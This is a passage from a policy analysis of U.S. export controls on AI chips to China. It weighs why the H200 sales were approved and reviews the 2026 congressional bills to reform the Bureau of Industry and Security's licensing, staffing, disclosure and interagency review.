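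**Revenue.** The government designed the testing requirement and the tariff to fit together, so it clearly wanted the money. But the partial approvals are strong evidence that revenue was not its main aim. At $30,000 a chip, a 25 percent tariff on all 3.4 million chips would have raised about $25.5 billion, while the approved chips could raise at most $6.6 billion. A government trying to maximize revenue would not have given up almost three-quarters of it. The tariff probably helped Trump defend a decision he favored for other reasons. It may also have made the government less willing to reconsider, since the tariff is due when a chip arrives for testing, even if Beijing later refuses to let the chip into China.

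Lobbying and the belief about Huawei are harder to separate than the other explanations, because Nvidia's lobbying largely consisted of promoting that belief. Huang argued for years that selling China less advanced chips would keep it from building its own. Trump now says the same in public, and on the day BIS released its remote-access rule in November 2026, he called selling such chips "a good thing, not a bad thing", according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*. He may have been persuaded by a sound argument, by a friend, or by both. In December 2025, Moolenaar asked Lutnick for the evidence and analysis behind the H200 decision. If government specialists had reached Huang's conclusion before he made his case, that would suggest the policy had a basis independent of his lobbying. If officials only looked for supporting evidence after Trump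 had decided, Huang's influence would be the more likely explanation.

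## Proposed reforms and which weaknesses they address

The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026) records that the committee approved 22 bills on April 22, most of them about export controls. Bills to give BIS more experts and a timetable met little or no opposition, while a bill that would let other departments require Commerce to start writing a rule passed by only 25 to 19. In January the committee had approved the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would give Congress a role in the process for selling AI chips to China.

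| Bill | Weakness it targets | Committee vote |
|---|---|---|
| BIS STRENGTH Act | Too few technical experts | 42–2 |
| Modernization of BIS's computer systems | Old, disconnected systems | 39–5 |
| BIS Licensing Efficiency Act | Slow decisions | 44–0 |
| BIS License Administration Enhancement Act | Unpublished rules and standards | 43–1 |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Approvals of AI chips for China | 42–2 |
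| Export Dispute Resolution Act | The Operating Committee chair's power | 44–0 |
| Interagency rulemaking bill (Baird) | Commerce's control over new rules | 25–19 |

None of these bills appears to have become law by December 5, 2026. The AI OVERWATCH Act is the closest, because congressional leaders have agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill.

### Staff, systems and investigations

The BIS STRENGTH Act would let the bureau appoint 25 technical experts and offer them competitive pay within existing federal limits, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam*. FDD Action, an advocacy group that backs the bill, gives semiconductor engineers as an example in its *Action Alert* (2026). The main objection is that this is too little, because the bureau has lost about four times as many people since 2024 and a good chip engineer can earn far more in industry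 than the government may pay. If some staff left because political appointees kept overruling them, new experts may leave for the same reason.

Commerce has taken little visible action on the four recommendations in GAO's June 2025 audit. It agreed to all of them, but in December 2025 it told GAO that it did not plan to respond further. GAO still considers them valid.

- **Write a long-term workforce plan.** BIS has asked Congress for hundreds of new posts but has published no such plan.
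- **Give the other departments all relevant information.** BIS told the auditors that a shared classified portal would help, but it has not announced one.
- **Consult the departments before changing their license conditions.** GAO was not satisfied with the change that BIS says it made in 2023.
- **Agree with them on written guidance about conditions.** BIS has announced no agreement to replace its disputed memorandum of 2014.

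Commerce may have meant only that it would send GAO no more paperwork. But the last two recommendations need no new law and almost no money, so a tight budget can't explain why they are still open.

The bill on computer systems would cover only BIS's own systems, but the licensing database that all the departments share belongs to the Defense Department. Another bill would station more export control officers abroad. The value of their inspections would still depend on how well the bureau chooses its targets, and the inspector general criticized its targeting.

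The committee also voted 44 to 0 to give the government ten years to bring an export control case. This would directly address a documented problem. BIS usually takes four to five years to investigate and close a case, and the general federal time limit is five years, so time can run out before BIS finishes investigating a violation it discovered late. However, companies would have to keep records for longer, and investigators would have less reason to hurry.

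### A deadline for license decisions

Representatives Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, and Darrell Issa, a Republican, introduced the *BIS Licensing Efficiency Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in April 2026. Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce "should" decide on a license application within 90 days of submission. This is weaker than the description by House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, who said the bill directs BIS to decide within 90 days. If there is no decision after 120 days, the Secretary "shall" tell the applicant the application's status and the reason for the delay, and request any missing information.

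A provision that uses "should" is normally advisory, so the new deadline would be less binding than the one in President Clinton's 1995 order, which uses "shall". It would be stricter in one respect, because the bill does not provide for pauses for questions or inspections. ECRA already advises Commerce to make its best efforts to reach licensing decisions generally within 30 days, but the average in 2025 was 62 days.

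A deadline helps most when an application is waiting for an officer, since managers can move people to late cases at the expense of other work. It helps much less when the departments have all agreed and the application is waiting for a policy decision. Suppose the California company submits its application for Malaysia on January 4, 2027, and by March only Kessler's approval is missing. The bill would do nothing for the company until May 4, 120 days after it applied, when Commerce would owe it an explanation. The bill does not specify how detailed the explanation must be, so "under review" might be enough.

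A binding deadline would be more forceful but riskier. Officials who were not ready to decide would have to approve the sale, deny it or return the application without action. A hurried officer would probably approve sensors bound for Japan, but would find it safer to refuse chips bound for China, particularly under a presumption of denial. Returning the application would be easiest, because that restarts the review period. Automatic approval at the deadline would prevent such stalling only if a return did not count as a decision, and it would reward front companies for filing applications too complicated to check in time. The actual bill has no penalty, so it avoids these risks but is easy to ignore.

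The proposed quarterly report to Congress would probably achieve more than the proposed deadline. BIS would have to report how many applications were at each stage, including those "on hold without action", and how many had been pending for at least 90 days, with a summary of the reasons. It would also have to give the median and average processing times, overall and by country. If the median were far below the average, Congress could tell that a minority of cases was very slow. The stage counts would help it see whether those cases were waiting for staff or for the bureau's leaders.

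But the report would go to two committees, with no requirement to publish it. BIS has also been late with the yearly report it already has to submit. The bill gives interagency referral, inspections and administrative backlog as examples of reasons for delay, and BIS could describe a hold by its leaders as "administrative backlog". GAO would also audit the licensing process and publish its findings within a year, but the department has stopped responding to an earlier set of findings.

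Meeks offered the bill as an amendment to the House defense bill in June. December reports on the final defense package mention only the AI OVERWATCH, Chip Security and Match acts.

### Unpublished letters and standards

The License Administration Enhancement Act deals mostly with officials' discretion and sets no deadline for license decisions. Senators Kevin Cramer and Andy Kim introduced a Senate version in June 2026 (Bennet, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Reform Bureau of Industry & Security*). Representative Michael McCaul sponsored the House version and offered it as an amendment to the defense bill the same month.

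McCaul's amendment would restrict "is-informed" letters, with which BIS privately tells a company that it needs a license for a particular product or customer. BIS used one for Nvidia's H20 in April 2025. BIS can issue these letters quickly and without a public rule, but competitors may not know about them and officials can drop them quietly. A letter would lapse within 60 days unless BIS published it or wrote its terms into the regulations. As literally worded, however, the amendment starts the 60 days when BIS issues a license under the letter, so if BIS granted no licenses, the letter could stay unpublished indefinitely.

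BIS would also have 90 days to publish the factors that officers should consider under a presumption of denial. Exporters know they need a good reason but not what counts as one. Published factors would let Congress and the other departments compare a decision with a standard, which would make it harder to favor a company because it had lobbied an official. They would also help a dishonest applicant write a convincing application. BIS could limit that risk by publishing the general factors and keeping secret the warning signs it looks for.

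The same bill would require technical advisory committees on eight subjects, including computing, biotechnology and aerospace. Each would meet at least every 120 days, and BIS would publish its members' names. The committees would include academics and security experts as well as industry specialists, which could give an understaffed bureau advice from people with no commercial stake in its decisions. But members would have to sign agreements not to disclose policy deliberations without authorization, so the public might never learn which company had asked for a higher threshold.

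### Congressional review of chip sales

The AI OVERWATCH Act addresses decisions like Trump's on the H200. The version Representative Brian Mast offered as an amendment to the defense bill in June would divide data-center chips into two classes. BIS would have to refuse every license to sell China a "restricted" chip, which includes any with a total processing performance (TPP) of 21,000 or more, such as Nvidia's B200. It could still license less powerful "covered" chips, such as the H200, but only after sending the application and the proposed license to two congressional committees and waiting 30 days, or 60 days in late summer.

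The restricted class also includes chips first marketed after January 1, 2026, with a TPP of 4,800 or more. The H200 would remain eligible, while a new chip a third as powerful would not. The stricter limit for new chips would stop companies from designing products to fit just below the main limit, as Nvidia did with the A800 and the H20.

Under Mast's text, Congress could block a sale by enacting a joint resolution within the 30 days. The President can veto a joint resolution, so Congress would usually need two-thirds of both houses to stop a sale that his administration had proposed. Mast compares the procedure to the one for arms exports, under which Congress passed three resolutions in 2019 against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Trump vetoed all three. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), introduced in April, has the waiting period but no provision for a blocking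 resolution.

The certifications required in both versions could matter more than the vote. Before approving a sale, BIS would have to certify that the government had no information indicating that the buyer had supported China's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities, even indirectly. It is hard to see how officials could have certified this for Tencent, which was already on the Pentagon's list when BIS approved 150,000 chips for it. BIS would also have to give Congress the analysis behind each certification, providing some of the evidence Congress now lacks on whether specialists supported a decision or only justified it afterward.

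Issa, who voted "present" in January, objected that "Congress is not a good regulator", according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*. He wanted the review at the start of the process so that it would not delay production. The number of cases would be manageable, since BIS approved only 21 applications for such chips in about five months. A more serious problem is that Nvidia's lobbyists would gain 30 days to lobby the committees, although the sale's opponents, who now often learn of a license only after BIS has granted it, would gain the same time.

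Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), by a former member of Congress who voted in 1998 to put commercial satellites under munitions rules, raises a broader objection. It argues that the change led foreign manufacturers to sell satellites without American parts. He fears the same will happen with chips, and cites Huawei's shipments of 572,000 AI processors in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. The satellite case is a fair warning about products that foreign firms can replace. The Huawei figures are weaker evidence, because Washington was willing to license H200 chips for most of that half-year and Beijing kept most of them out.

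Senate leaders put the act in their package of changes to the defense bill in July and cut its ban on the most powerful chips from two years to 18 months (*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, reposted by the Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026). The defense bill that the House passed that month had no comparable provisions (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, 2026). The White House supplied language on overseas data centers but had not endorsed the act by November (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). On December 3 Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, gave the leaders the last approval they needed. Eastland reports that the chip bills changed little, but the final text was not yet public the next day, so it is unclear whether Congress would get its blocking resolution.

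### License data, company contacts and later jobs

Congress has already enacted one disclosure reform, a 2025 law that requires BIS to report each year on license applications involving companies on the Entity List and the military end-user list. Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* points out that Congress could already request this information. Now Congress will receive it without having to ask. An earlier bill in the Congressional Record would have required reports every 90 days, early enough for Congress to see them while many of the sales could still be stopped.

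Companies have a good argument against publishing such reports, because a license application can reveal a seller's customers, prices and future products to Chinese competitors. Most of that harm fades with time, so BIS could publish the buyer, quantity and decision after a year or two and leave out prices. Mast's release of the chip license data in November 2026, which named buyers and quantities about six months after the last approvals, is a limited precedent. Nvidia had just stopped its H200 sales, so the release is a poor test of how disclosure affects an active business.

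The proposals do the least about companies' private access to officials. None of the 22 titles in the April vote mentions a log of company contacts or limits on officials' later employment. The closest measure is a bill to reward and protect whistleblowers, which passed 43 to 1. It might encourage BIS employees to come forward with some of the allegations they have so far made anonymously, but it would depend on someone being willing to report a problem after it had happened.

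BIS could, at little expense, log the date, company, official and application for every call about a pending case, so that Congress could test whether the calls affect licensing decisions. Some firms might become more reluctant to share technical details, and the log would not cover conversations with the President. Longer limits on officials' later employment would have a bigger drawback, because they would make the bureau's jobs less attractive just as it was trying to recruit 25 engineers on government pay.

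### A stronger vote for other departments

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Export Dispute Resolution Act* (2026) revives Representative McCormick's proposal that the Operating Committee decide cases involving Russia and arms-embargoed countries, including China, by majority vote. Under the act, the chair would decide only when there was no majority.

This would change less than one might expect from the argument over the chair. Defense would still need both State and Energy to outvote Commerce, as it does on appeal now, and a tie would still favor the chair. Defense would mainly gain the ability to win without appealing. A vote would add little delay, but it could make decisions less predictable, because three departments could refuse a sale that the regulations appear to allow, and the chair could no longer stop them.

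Representative Jim Baird's bill goes further. The version he offered for the defense bill would let State, Defense or Energy propose an export rule to the cabinet-level Export Administration Review Board, which would have to vote within 30 days, or 60 if a member needed more information and the proposer agreed. If a majority approved, Commerce would have to begin writing the rule. The power would expire after three years. Baird argued in a statement published by Capitol Releases that more input from other departments would help keep American technology from China's military.

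The bill targets delays like the 49 months it took to restrict remote access to chips, but might not have shortened that one. Treasury and the National Security Council, which directed the November 2026 rule, would have no vote on the board. The secretaries on the board all serve the same President and would be unlikely to force a rule he did not want. Commerce would have to begin work on a rule but would have no deadline for finishing it. Most of the people who can turn a proposal into a workable threshold are at BIS, so each rule the board forced on them would take time from another.

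Judging by their titles, none of the April bills would take licensing away from Commerce altogether. The 1998 satellite decision did this for one industry, and a law signed in January 2013 let the government move most satellites back. Much of the damage from the 1998 decision came from munitions rules, which have no general exemption for foreign products with a small share of American parts. A transfer that kept the dual-use rules might therefore do less harm, but the new licensing office could still take over applications without the people who understood them, as BIS did with firearms in 2020.

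### After January 2027

Democrats take control of both houses on January 3, 2027. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee and its likely next chair, would be well placed to revive the Licensing Efficiency Act. He may be less keen on writing chip thresholds into law. The committee Democrats' *Meeks Issues Statement on Passage of Democratic Export Control Bills* quotes him as saying that Congress should not legislate "sweeping or overly detailed technological requirements", which he considers the work of BIS and the other departments.

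He also complained that the committee had not held BIS to account, and the change of control makes closer oversight much more likely. Hearings, subpoenas and requests for license files do not need the President's signature. They could produce the call records, draft rules and staff advice needed to settle some of the disputes about Nvidia, though the administration could resist handing over internal advice.

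New laws still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. His former AI adviser, David Sacks, opposed the AI OVERWATCH Act, but Trump has repeatedly supported keeping Blackwell chips from China. Attaching the act to the defense bill makes it harder for him to veto, and Congress enacted the fiscal 2021 defense bill over his veto, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). But the House passed its version of the current bill by only 216 votes to 212, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes unresolved disputes over military spending and Iran.

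If the package becomes law, BIS will have to certify individual chip sales, write rules on tracking chips and help press allies to restrict chipmaking tools. Mast's text would remove some licensing work by letting trusted American companies send chips to their own data centers in most countries without a license, but BIS would first have to write the standards for deciding which companies to trust. The reports on the package mention no provision for the 25 experts.
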